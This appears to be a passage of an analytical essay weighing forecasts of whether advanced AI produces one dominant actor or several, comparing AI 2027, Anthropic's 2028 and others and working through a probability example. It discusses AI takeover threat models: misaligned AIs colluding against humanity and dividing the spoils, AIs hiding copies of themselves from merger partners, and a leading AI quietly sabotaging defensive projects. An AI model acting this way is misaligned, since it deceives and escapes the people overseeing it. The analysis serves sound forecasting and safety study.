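AIs with different values might also merge. Two of them could build a joint successor that pursued a weighted combination of their goals, then hand everything over to it. The AI 2027 scenario includes a merger of this kind. Both sides could gain because fighting destroys resources. Suppose one AI has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. If they fight, the stronger AI can expect an average of 56 percent of the original total, and its opponent 24 percent. Any division that gives the stronger AI between 56 and 76 percent is better for both.

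The bargain can still fail if they disagree about who would win. If the stronger AI thinks it has a 90 percent chance and the weaker one thinks it has a 40 percent chance, they expect 72 and 32 percent of the original total from fighting. Together they want 104 percent, so no division satisfies both. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its strength, as Fearon argued about human states. They might settle the disagreement by showing each other their capabilities, but this could reveal weaknesses the other could attack.

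A merger would also require each AI to check what the successor really valued and whether the other AI had hidden a copy of itself. Researchers today cannot reliably read an AI's goals from its parameters. More capable AIs might do better, since they could inspect each other's code, which humans cannot do with each other's minds, but they might also be better at hiding things. The case for merger therefore depends on inspection improving faster than deception. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein effectively assume the opposite in their model, in which AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

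Negotiation between states is also difficult because a promise one side makes before gaining overwhelming power may not bind it afterwards. Patell and Guest list ways the United States might make such a promise more believable. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI systems, use hardware to keep AIs from gaining certain capabilities, or limit who inside the government may use the most powerful AIs. Delaney thinks such measures would help a little, but that a government would be reluctant to restrict itself this tightly and that normal international pressure would not constrain it once it dominated.

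Shared danger could make agreement easier. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a series of mathematical games about the race to include accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. How large the risks must be depends on how much more states value dominance than shared power. If a state was sure it could reach superintelligence first by breaking an agreement, and valued sharing power half as much as sole dominance, it would keep the agreement only if it thought racing carried more than a 50 percent risk of catastrophe. If it valued sharing power 90 percent as much, a risk above 10 percent would be enough. A government that mainly wants security should therefore be much easier to persuade than one that wants to rule the world.

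In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw few signs of such an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers, both limited only by money and physical constraints.

Talks have started since then. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China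 agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which is not legally binding.

None of these steps limits how capable an AI system may be or lets one state inspect another's projects. They could make a government less likely to attack because it misread an accident, and they might lead to verification later. For now, they are too weak to have much effect on forecasts of whether AI will produce one dominant actor or several.

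### How a sole winner could split

Anyone who forecasts a single winner also has to explain why that winner would stay united. Davidson's bloc might not, because its partners might leave one another behind. A winning state could also split over who should lead it next, or because the small group that controlled its AI quarrelled with the army or the rest of the government. Advanced AI might make succession disputes rarer, since an AI can be copied and does not have to die.

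The winner's AI systems could also divide among themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues describe AI research by AI as the work of a population of systems that design their successors, and they compare controlling it to steering a large institution that can drift away from its mission. If the population drifts in more than one direction, the winner's AIs may end up with different goals. Suppose each new generation has a 1 percent chance of producing some copies whose goals conflict with the rest. After 100 generations, the chance of at least one such split is about 63 percent. The winner could check each generation more carefully, but that would slow its progress, so it would be tempted not to while it still had rivals.

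Unlike a rival country, a group that broke away from the winner would already have the winner's technology, so it would have almost no lag. In the timing model, the majority would prevail only if it could attack faster than the group could defend itself. But the group would control few of the winner's computers, factories and weapons, and the majority might be able to switch off its chips before it acted. A rebellion would be more likely to succeed if it controlled much of the winner's hardware, or if nobody noticed it before it gained that control.

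Distance could make such rebellions harder to prevent. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a winner that settled other star systems could not supervise its AIs there directly and would have to rely on them to keep the goals it gave them. Bostrom's singleton would also have to prevent threats from within, and a winner that could defeat every rival on Earth might still fail to prevent those.

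## What published forecasts assume, and what critics asked them to state

A published forecast usually combines several of these mechanisms, and readers often have to work out which ones produce its conclusion. The seven publications compared here answer the four questions very differently, and some never address a question their conclusion depends on.

### Seven publications and their answers

The best known forecast is AI 2027, a story of about 50 pages that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Kokotajlo said that at each point he and his co-authors wrote down what they thought most likely to happen next. In the story, companies automate AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. The story then has two endings. In the first, the leading American company,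 OpenBrain, races ahead, wrongly believing that it has made its AI safe, and the AI takes over. In the second, OpenBrain slows down, the American companies merge, and people keep control. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), praises the emphasis on recursive self-improvement but finds only the first ending realistic, attributing the second to "wildly optimistic miracles".

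AI 2040, which Kokotajlo's group published in 2026, is a recommendation in the form of a story. The United States and China agree to make their AI research transparent to each other and to slow it down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes governments follow his group's advice. It therefore describes how two powers might survive but does not estimate how likely that is.

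Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible results of the competition between the United States and China. In the first, the United States tightens its controls on chip exports and stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, and democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. In the second, the United States does neither, and Chinese developers catch up with the frontier or come close.

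Jake Sullivan, a former American national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe eight possible worlds instead of choosing one future. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), the worlds differ in whether AI progresses to superintelligence or reaches a plateau, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The essay first appeared in Foreign Affairs, and the Turkish website Kritik Bakış (2026) reprinted it.

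Two of the other publications are online forum essays. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives probabilities for one dominant country, several powers and catastrophe. The other argues that people should take multipolar scenarios more seriously, but does not try to show that they are more likely. The last publication, *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, presents near-equality between the United States and China as good news for AI governance. It comes from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation that is updating its own scenarios for 2050.

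| Publication | Does a lead grow? | Can it become control? | What do rivals do? | Do actors stay separate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Yes, once AI automates AI research | Yes, for an AI or for the American project | Too little to stop the leader | No, companies or AIs merge | One |
| AI 2040 | Yes, unless governments slow research | Yes, even for one company's chief executive | Sign and keep an agreement | Two states under shared limits | Two, at least until 2040 |
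| Anthropic | Yes, if the follower is short of chips | It brings influence over rules, with no final victory | Evade controls and distil models | Treats democracies as one side | Two, with one far ahead or both close |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Open: depends on how easy copying is | Perhaps, if AI becomes superintelligent | Open: China races or holds back | Mostly assumes states | Varies by world |
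| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | Yes | Yes, by disabling other countries' militaries | Sabotage, accept concessions or sign a treaty | States may share one project | One 17%, several 25%, catastrophe 58% |
| Forum essay on multipolar AI | Open: slower progress helps small actors | Treats this as a danger to avoid | Cooperate with help from their own AIs | Yes, if designers keep systems decentralised | No forecast |
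| Institute for Security Studies | No, the follower has nearly caught up | No, if parity holds | Negotiate, perhaps only after a crisis | Yes, in its argument about parity | Two, or a China-centred order in its worst case |

The results in the last column are not directly comparable because Anthropic is writing about 2028, while *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* counts a world as multipolar only if no country gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the century. Both could be right if two blocs compete in 2028 and one dominates in 2040.

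### What a lead of seven months is worth

The Institute for Security Studies reports that China is about seven months behind the United States, which it equates with a 2.7 percent difference in model performance, and concludes that the two are essentially level. In the same article, it takes its view of how fast AI will progress from AI 2027 and accepts that recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027 or a few years later.

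These two positions are hard to combine. If AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, the leader could do a great deal in seven months. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, wrote that at the speed of takeoff he expects, a follower six months behind would probably not survive. Seven months could amount to parity if progress stays near its present pace, or if ideas spread so easily that the lag shrinks as research accelerates. The institute would need to assume one of these, and the first would contradict the forecast it cites.

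Its main evidence is an analogy with nuclear weapons, which a country has used in war only when no other country had them. But the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis. Deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after a first strike, which does not require equal arsenals. By that reasoning, a country well behind in AI could still be safe, while one that was nearly level could be vulnerable if its opponent found a way to disarm it.

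Anthropic expects the American advantage in chips to compound through AI research, so that American models pull further ahead. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It thinks Chinese developers have stayed close because they are talented, get around the export controls and distil American models. Anthropic thinks that stopping the evasion and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

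The argument depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from those routes. If most of it comes from published research and independent rediscovery, stricter controls would widen the gap less. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips and models it wants to restrict, so its estimate needs independent support.

Anthropic's two scenarios also cover only half of the possible combinations of US action and Chinese progress. In one, Washington acts and China falls behind, and in the other, Washington fails to act and China catches up. Anthropic gives some reasons to doubt that China could keep up under strict controls, such as its difficulty in making advanced memory chips. But if China might fall behind without stricter controls, or catch up despite them, Washington's choice affects the number of leading powers less than the two scenarios suggest.

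Anthropic and the Institute for Security Studies also disagree about cooperation. Anthropic expects talks with China on safety to go best while the United States has a large lead, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. The Institute for Security Studies thinks the two powers will accept shared rules only if they are roughly equal. A close race could well make companies less careful and also give governments more reason to negotiate. Neither publication provides evidence about which effect is larger.

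### Reading the numbers in one forecast

Among the seven publications, only *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* derives probabilities for each result. Its writer gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project tries to dominate and a one-third chance that it aims for several powers. An attempt to dominate avoids catastrophe a quarter of the time, and an attempt at a multipolar world avoids it three-quarters of the time:

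- One dominant country: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 percent
- Several powers: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 percent
- Catastrophe: the remaining 7/12, or about 58 percent

The essay puts the chance of catastrophe at 58 percent, and about 50 of those 58 percentage points come from failed attempts to dominate. If the world avoids catastrophe, the chance of a single dominant country is 40 percent. That figure excludes AI takeovers, which the essay counts as catastrophes even if one AI is then in sole control. If every catastrophe ended with one AI in sole control, the overall chance of one dominant actor would be 75 percent.

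A commenter objected that the essay seemed to assume a country would gain a decisive advantage before AI became a threat to everyone, a large claim it did not defend. The writer replied that the forecast's most likely outcome was an AI takeover, and sympathised with the complaint that the opening paragraphs did not make this clear. The forecast's numbers had included that outcome from the start, but the description of rising and falling nations led the commenter to read it as a different forecast.

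### Whether rivals and their defences stay weak

The best-known challenge to the single winner in AI 2027 came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) summarises the scenario as ending by 2030 either in utopia, from the American point of view, or in the death of everyone. Buterin expected AI to develop more slowly, but for the sake of argument he mostly accepted the scenario up to the point where the AI kills people, and asked whether it could do so.

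In the scenario, an AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030. Buterin argued that the world's second-strongest AI should by then be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings, which would make a biological attack much less effective. He also wanted individuals to have AI systems that run on their own machines and are loyal to them. He preferred protecting potential victims to hunting for attackers, because a hostile AI could take over a central surveillance system. He worried about the common assumption that the only path forward is to build one dominant AI, make sure it is aligned, and win the race.

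Kokotajlo agreed that careful preparation by a rival company with a friendly AI could defeat any particular method of attack, and he too opposed relying on one dominant AI. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI. He doubted this because he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

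Tom Davidson's argument about one country outgrowing the world rests partly on how slowly technology spreads. In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, he replied that a takeover would need years of physical construction, so a six-month delay should not be fatal. In the timing model, if an attack takes 24 months to prepare and the defender is six months behind, the defender survives if it can build its defences in less than 18 months. If the attack takes only five months, the defender loses however fast it builds. Buterin's and Davidson's positions therefore depend on the attack requiring slow physical work, while Kokotajlo's is stronger if persuasion, hacking or political manoeuvring would be enough.

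The AI researcher Abram Demski argued that if the best AIs formed a coalition, they would also be responsible for producing the defensive technology, and could fail to do so or deliver poor versions. He thought Buterin's picture required a world with many more independent powers than AI 2027 contains. Even hundreds of leading companies might not be enough, because they would train similar AIs on similar data. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide what they won.

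Others asked whether one of those AIs might side with people. An AI that must split everything three ways with its partners might do better by helping humanity in exchange for 80 percent. A critic answered that people could neither enforce such a deal nor trust any tool the AI gave them to check it.

Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's employees could detect sabotage by asking their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and checking whether it had left out an obviously good idea that human experts had listed separately. Kokotajlo compared this to the public's position towards OpenAI today. Outsiders could propose good ways to limit the company's power, but if OpenAI ignored them, most people would not conclude that it had bad intentions. Finnveden thought it mattered how many people were suspicious. OpenAI could ignore a few non-profits, but probably not the government and most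 of civil society together. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose staff all distrusted their AI would be in a different situation, though he expected the leadership to trust it.

The exchange began with air filters and ended with the question of whether enough of the leading company's staff would doubt their AI early, which would give others time to catch up or prepare. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders are persuaded that their AI is safe. That answers the question, but a reader could easily take it for a plot detail.

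### Criticism of the curves behind AI 2027

Other critics focused on the calculations that accompany AI 2027, arguing about when AI would reach certain abilities and how fast it would then improve. They did not discuss how many actors would survive, but much of what they found matters for that question.

A computational physicist examined the code behind the forecast of when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of the forecast's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes people. The forecasters gave about a 40 percent chance to an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and another 40 percent to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one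 before.

If the first doubling of the horizon takes T months and each later one takes a fraction α less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into T/α months. With the forecasters' central values of 4.5 months and 10 percent, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. One reader changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. The result is very sensitive to the 10 percent figure, but the forecasters treated it as certain and allowed it to vary only in a later version.

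The critic also found that the "exponential" option was not really exponential, because the model separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Choosing that option therefore did not remove the feedback loop from the forecast.

The choice of growth curve affects the forecast number of winners as well as the date. Davidson argues that a small lead between countries widens under superexponential growth but not under exponential growth, and Buterin made the same point about AIs in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A sudden leap would be the worst case, because whoever made it first could find the remaining improvements before anyone else.

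The forecasters' own numbers illustrate his point. If a follower moves along the same curve as the leader but seven months behind, a doubling every 4.5 months keeps the leader's time horizon about 2.9 times as long as the follower's. With the superexponential curve, the leader's horizon is 2.6 times as long at the start, 44 times after three years and about 2,750 times after three and a half. The time horizon measures only one kind of ability, and if ideas spread, the follower would not stay seven months behind. But using the superexponential curve already assumes much of the case for a single winner.

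The critic fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 measurements. Both matched closely, so the available data could not show which was right. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A forecaster could therefore have used the same measurements to argue either that the front-runner would keep its lead permanently or that several companies would remain comparable for a long time.

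The forecasters replied to much of this and corrected several errors, including a graph on the project's website that their model had not produced. The critic withdrew one accusation, that the write-up had left out a parameter. The correspondence led to a better model, but nearly a million people had visited the website before it began.

Another dispute concerned definitions. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected to the forecast, but after a discussion with one of the forecast's defenders, its writer conceded that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The writer suggested that the forecasters explain near the top which activities a "superhuman coder" and a "superhuman AI researcher" would perform. Forecasts of one or several winners have the same problem with words such as "actor" and "decisive".

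### Assumptions at the front, and the forecasters' reply

Several critics argued that a forecast should begin with the assumptions that strongly constrain its model. AI 2027's public text left some of these to the appendices. One critic considered the ranges chosen for individual parameters much less important than the basic beliefs that AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, that AI could massively expand industry and chip production, and that computer chips would keep improving. This critic thought these beliefs largely determined the conclusion, so further work should test them.

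A sceptical reader also worried that some people would see the forecast's pages of numbers, feel unable to argue with expert research, and accept the conclusion without knowing what it depended on. Another reader thought the model was a reasonable way to write down its makers' beliefs but would not convince anyone who already doubted an intelligence explosion.

One of the forecasters agreed that the group had not given priority to sceptics with detailed objections, and shared the worry about misplaced trust in numbers. But he denied that the model assumed a software-driven explosion, because a substantial share of its simulations contained none. In a tenth of them, superintelligence arrived only after 2100, if at all. People who disagreed could enter their own estimates and get a probability below 50 percent.

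The reply is accurate about the simulations, but most readers saw the story, in which the explosion happens. The simulations also produce dates for milestones. To estimate the chance of a single winner from them, a reader would need to know what share of the runs contain an explosion, and how often one actor would win with an explosion and without one. The forecasters gave some information about the share of runs, but the two win rates depend on leaks, rivals and defences, which the simulations do not represent.

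The other publications would also read differently if they stated their assumptions first. Anthropic's might begin with the claims that chips are the main constraint on Chinese developers and that controls can keep chips away from them. The Institute for Security Studies could begin with its assumption that a seven-month lag would stay unimportant even if AI improved itself. Sullivan and Feldman do state their assumptions first, but they do not estimate how likely each one is. Their questions are also linked, because they expect that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing. The world in which the United States has a unipolar moment might therefore soon turn into a different one.

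### What people who expect several powers have to explain

Critics have made the same demand of forecasters who expect several powers. In one forum discussion, a participant expected a gradual takeoff, with AIs that follow their owners' intentions, to leave many more powers than the older scenario in which one AI takes over within hours or weeks. The participant also thought governments and the public would react strongly once AI began to transform daily life. The essay's writer replied that having several powers was the problem and so could not also be the solution, and asked for a scenario in which such a world stays safe.

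Someone then asked what makes the present world safe, since it also has several powers. The reason could not be that defenders have the advantage, because nuclear and biological weapons already favour attackers. The essay's writer argued that advanced AI could change the situation, because it might let one side win without being destroyed in return and might spread much more widely than nuclear weapons have. The participants who preferred several powers answered that rule by a single power has historically gone badly for everyone else, especially when the ruler had nothing to fear from mistreating people.

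That answer is a reason to want several powers, but it doesn't explain what would preserve them. A forecaster who expects them to last still has to name a mechanism, which might be nuclear deterrence, the spread of ideas, or a treaty that each side can verify. The worry about wide proliferation needs a different answer, because deterrence works best when there are few opponents and each knows who attacked it.

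The forum essay in favour of multipolar scenarios is candid about this gap. Its writer says that there are few coherent visions of such a world and asks readers for more. The essay lists technologies that could help:

- personal AIs that find and negotiate agreements for their owners;
- AIs that can read each other's code and so check whether the other will cooperate;
- software built from isolated parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not gain the rest.

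These would mostly help many actors to live together. For most of the factors that could affect whether one actor pulls ahead of the others, such as government policy, open models and economies of scale, the essay gives only a checklist. The exception is the time before very advanced AI arrives, because more time lets smaller actors catch up and the advantages of open models accumulate.

Sceptics of a sudden AI takeover have received a similar request. In one exchange, a participant who thought an intelligence explosion was fairly likely asked a sceptic to describe concretely what would happen instead. The participant had tried to imagine power passing quickly from people to AIs without a violent takeover, but could not think of a version that made sense. If the sceptic wrote the story, the two could find where they disagreed.

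Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write a page on defensive technologies that people could start building now, a page on where events would first depart from AI 2027, and up to three pages on how the misaligned AIs would then fail to take over by about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck, because nobody would be able to build the necessary defensive tools before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining whoever was building them. A reader, shanzson, thought AI 2027 might underestimate people's ability to coordinate and defend themselves, and took up the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a version inspired by Buterin.

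The request is reasonable when someone recommends a plan, as Buterin did, since a plan that nobody can describe in detail probably has a flaw. It is less fair to someone who only doubts a forecast. A doubter may think that dozens of outcomes are possible and that none is more than a few percent likely. Their failure to pick one is not evidence for the forecast they doubt.

### What a detailed story exposes and what it hides

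Kokotajlo uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing plans by writing them out as stories. He argued in the Lawfare interview that many plans for handling AI turn out not to work when people think through how they would be carried out, and that those who expect society to muddle through should describe what that would look like.

In AI 2040, nothing important happens until the United States and China make their deal, because the American government waits for China before regulating its own companies. Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Lawfare that he possibly regretted this. He now thinks it more realistic that serious domestic rules would come first and make the deal easier to reach. The plan was written as a sequence of events, which made the assumption about their order easy to see and question.

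Stories are worse at showing how likely something is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance of happening. AI 2027 claims only that its story is plausible and perhaps the single most likely one, but a reader who finds each step convincing can easily overestimate the chance of the whole sequence.

There is a further difficulty when the question is how many actors will survive. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose the most likely continuation at each point, and a single winner may be the most likely continuation even when several survivors are more likely overall. For example, a forecaster might believe the following about the early stages of a takeoff:

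| What happens next | Probability | Leading actors |
|---|---|---|
| One company pulls away | 40% | One |
| Two companies stay level | 25% | Several |
| Followers catch up by copying | 20% | Several |
| Rivals sabotage the leader | 15% | Several |

The story has one company pulling away because that is the most likely single event, even though this forecaster sees a 60 percent chance of several leading actors. The reverse could also happen: if there were many routes to a single winner and one common route to a stalemate, the story would end in a stalemate even if a single winner were more likely overall. Readers can't tell from the story alone which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely.

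Kokotajlo acknowledged in his reply to Buterin that real events would probably be messier than AI 2027, which was tidy partly because he and his co-authors were under pressure to keep it short and simple. For instance, he could imagine a messy war instead of a single successful attack. This matters to the number of winners because each delay or partial failure gives other actors time to catch up.

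By contrast, Sullivan and Feldman's grid of eight worlds keeps the alternatives in view, which makes it hard to mistake any one of them for the forecast. But each world gets only a few paragraphs, and the grid shows what Washington should do in each world more clearly than how one world would turn into another. A forecaster could use the grid to decide which stories to write, then write them to see which worlds are unstable.

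An author's choice of branches also limits what a scenario can test. AI 2027 has two endings, which split when OpenBrain decides whether to slow down. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the race ending most resembles a takeover by AI and the slowdown ending most resembles one country's hegemony. Comparing them shows readers a good deal about the value of caution inside the leading company, but much less about whether that company's lead would have lasted. Testing that would have required a third ending in which a rival stayed a few weeks behind.

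## Turning stated mechanisms into a probability: a worked example

The simulations behind AI 2027 give no probability of a single winner. In the example below, an imaginary forecaster makes a rough estimate by combining Kokotajlo's distinction between leads in ideas and leads in time with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's attack rule. All the inputs are round numbers chosen to illustrate the method, and nobody has measured most of them.

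### The question and the inputs

The forecaster asks whether, by the end of 2035, one state will have disabled its closest rival's advanced AI and be able to stop the rival from rebuilding it. A state and the companies under its jurisdiction count as one actor. A large economic lead is not enough, and neither is an advantage that its owner never uses.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Leader's lead today | 120 days |
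| Speed-up of research in both states | 10 times |
| Attack time | 30 days, standard deviation 10 |
| Defence time | 10 days, standard deviation 4 |
| Chance that the states hoard their discoveries | 50% |
| Chance that the leader acts if it could win | 30% |

The 120-day lead is close to the four months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in early 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a forecaster considering those two countries might start with a longer lead.

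The forecast assumes that the tenfold speed-up happens before 2035. A forecaster who gives that a 50 percent chance has to halve the final figure, then add any chance that one actor becomes dominant without the speed-up.

The attack and defence times apply to AIs that can already plan and carry out such operations at the faster pace. Today's AIs cannot, so a four-month lead does not let anyone win now.

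### The calculation

The first step is to find the lag after research speeds up. Under Kokotajlo's correction, it falls from 120 days to 12 if most useful discoveries spread, and stays at 120 if both states hoard everything. The forecaster sets the lag's standard deviation at a third of its length, or 4 days in the first case and 40 in the second.

Under the attack rule, the leader could win if the lag plus the defence time exceeds the attack time. The forecaster treats all three durations as independent and normally distributed.

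If discoveries spread:

- Mean: 12 + 10 − 30 = −8 days
- Standard deviation: √(4² + 4² + 10²) = √132, or about 11.5 days
- Zero is 0.70 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance is about 0.24

If the states hoard them:

- Mean: 120 + 10 − 30 = 100 days
- Standard deviation: √(40² + 4² + 10²) = √1,716, or about 41.4 days
- Zero is 2.41 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance is about 0.99

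With even odds between the two cases, the chance that the leader could win is 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.62. But *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* mentions that an actor able to take over the world might be too cautious or too ethical to do so. Multiplying 0.62 by the 30 percent chance that the leader acts gives about 0.19.

That 19 percent is an average of two different results, about 7 percent if discoveries spread and 30 percent if they do not. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to reporting only an average when the steps of a forecast are very uncertain. He puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but prefers to show the whole range because "means are misleading". For someone placing a bet, the average is still the right number. The range helps the forecaster see what to find out next, in this case whether discoveries spread.

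### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input and leaves the others alone. When a time changes, its standard deviation changes in proportion.

| Input | Lower value | Forecast | Higher value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead today | 60 days | 16% | 240 days | 24% |
| Speed-up of research | 5 times | 24% | 20 times | 16% |
| Attack time | 15 days | 27% | 60 days | 15% |
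| Defence time | 5 days | 17% | 20 days | 23% |
| Chance of hoarding | 25% | 13% | 75% | 24% |
| Chance that the leader acts | 15% | 9% | 60% | 37% |

The chance that the leader acts affects the forecast most, because it multiplies everything else. If it stays at 30 percent, no change to the other inputs can push the forecast above 30 percent. A lead of seven months instead of four would raise the forecast only to 23 percent.

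Halving and doubling treats all the inputs as equally uncertain, but the attack time is probably much more uncertain than the rest. If the attack takes six months, the forecast falls to about 4 percent, and if it takes a year, to under 1 percent. Pimpale estimated that a disarming nuclear strike would take at least two years to prepare. A forecaster who thinks the leader would have to disarm a nuclear-armed rival first would therefore get an answer close to zero, however fast ideas spread.

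Testing a forecast with only small changes to its inputs can make it look more robust than it is. RAND varied key parameters in its illustrative cases by 20 percent in either direction and found that the type of outcome almost never changed. The same test on the attack time here gives forecasts between 17 and 21 percent, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the attack time could be wrong by a factor of ten.

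If the forecaster widens the ranges by doubling all the standard deviations, the forecast stays at 19 percent. The chance that the leader could win rises from 0.24 to 0.36 if discoveries spread and falls from 0.99 to 0.89 if they do not. These changes nearly cancel, but only because the forecaster gave the two cases even odds.

### When inputs move together

So far each input has varied separately, and RAND's simulations also drew every parameter independently, but one cause often changes several inputs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which AIs have access to fewer resources. With an attack time of 100 days, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51, the leader wins by a day. If scarcity makes both attack and defence take 50 percent longer and leaves the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 days, the follower is ready after 126, and both survive. A forecaster who considered only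 the slower defence would have expected scarcity to help the leader.

Faster research could shorten the attack time as well as the lag. Suppose discoveries spread, and the forecaster is unsure whether research will become 5 or 20 times faster. The lag is then 24 days with the slower speed-up and 6 with the faster one. If the attack and defence times stay at 30 and 10 days, the chance that the leader could win is 0.62 in the slower case and 0.10 in the faster one, an average of 0.36. But if attack and defence also speed up, they take 60 and 20 days in the slower case and 15 and 5 in the faster one. All three times then keep the same proportions, so the chance is 0.24 in both cases.

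The lag and the attack time can also be correlated within a single case if both depend on how quickly AIs can do research. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the result falls by 2 × 0.8 × 4 × 10 = 64. In the case where discoveries spread, this reduces the standard deviation from 11.5 to 8.2 days and the leader's chance from 0.24 to 0.17. The final forecast falls only from 19 to 17 percent.

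The forecast changes much more if hoarding and acting are linked. A leader that is almost certain to win has more reason to attack, and a government willing to keep its discoveries secret may also be more willing to use them. If the leader would act half the time when discoveries are hoarded and a tenth of the time when they spread, its average chance of acting is still 30 percent, but the forecast rises to 26 percent. If the two figures are reversed, perhaps because secretive governments tend to be cautious, the forecast falls to 11 percent.

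The forecaster can reduce this problem by basing the 30 percent mostly on how a leader would behave in the hoarding case, which accounts for about four-fifths of the chance that the leader could win. In that case, the leader would have a lead of several months and little doubt about the result.

### Routes outside the attack rule

The calculation covers one kind of victory, over one rival, in one attempt. It leaves out the possibility that a rival sabotages the leader's project before the attack is ready. If sabotage had a 25 percent chance of succeeding, the forecast would fall from 19 to 14 percent. The calculation includes nuclear retaliation only indirectly, through the attack time and the leader's willingness to act.

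The leader might also outgrow its rival without attacking. In RAND's simulations, the leader typically took about ten years or more to reach a hundredfold income gap, so even if the race started now, the leader usually would not reach that gap by 2035.

Neither case lets the lead grow beyond 120 days, although *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists ways it might. The leading project may attract more talent and investment, collect more data from its users, or lobby for regulations that keep competitors out. These advantages would hardly change the hoarding case, where the leader could already win 99 percent of the time, but they could matter a lot where discoveries spread, since doubling the lag from 12 days to 24 raises the leader's chance from 24 percent to 62 percent.

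States might also merge their programmes by agreement. The forecaster's question does not count a merger, because no actor has disabled another, but a merger could still produce a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If a forecaster counted such mergers and gave them a 10 percent chance in the 81 percent of cases without a successful attack, the probability of one dominant actor would rise to about 27 percent. That change is larger than most of those in the table, and it comes from broadening the definition and adding one guess.

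### Whether multiplying steps gives answers that are too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that breaking an event into many stages and multiplying the probabilities usually gives an answer that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the 2016 Republican nomination.

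*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes his three objections. First, the probability of each later stage should assume that all the earlier ones happened, but people who only imagine this rarely change their minds enough. Someone who actually saw Trump win the early stages would have become much more confident about the rest. Second, people forget that an event can happen by a route that skips some stages. Third, they tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

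Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, applied these objections to a blogger's estimate of the risk from superintelligent AI. The blogger gave a 90 percent chance that people build such AI, 30 percent that ordinary training fails to align it, 30 percent that better methods also fail, 40 percent that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and 80 percent that it can then defeat humanity. Multiplied together, these give 2.6 percent. Harms replied that the stages left out other routes to disaster, such as people misusing an aligned AI or gradually losing influence to AIs. He also showed that plausible figures for each stage can produce an extreme result. For example, if humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving each year with superintelligence, its chance of dying out within a century is 63 percent.

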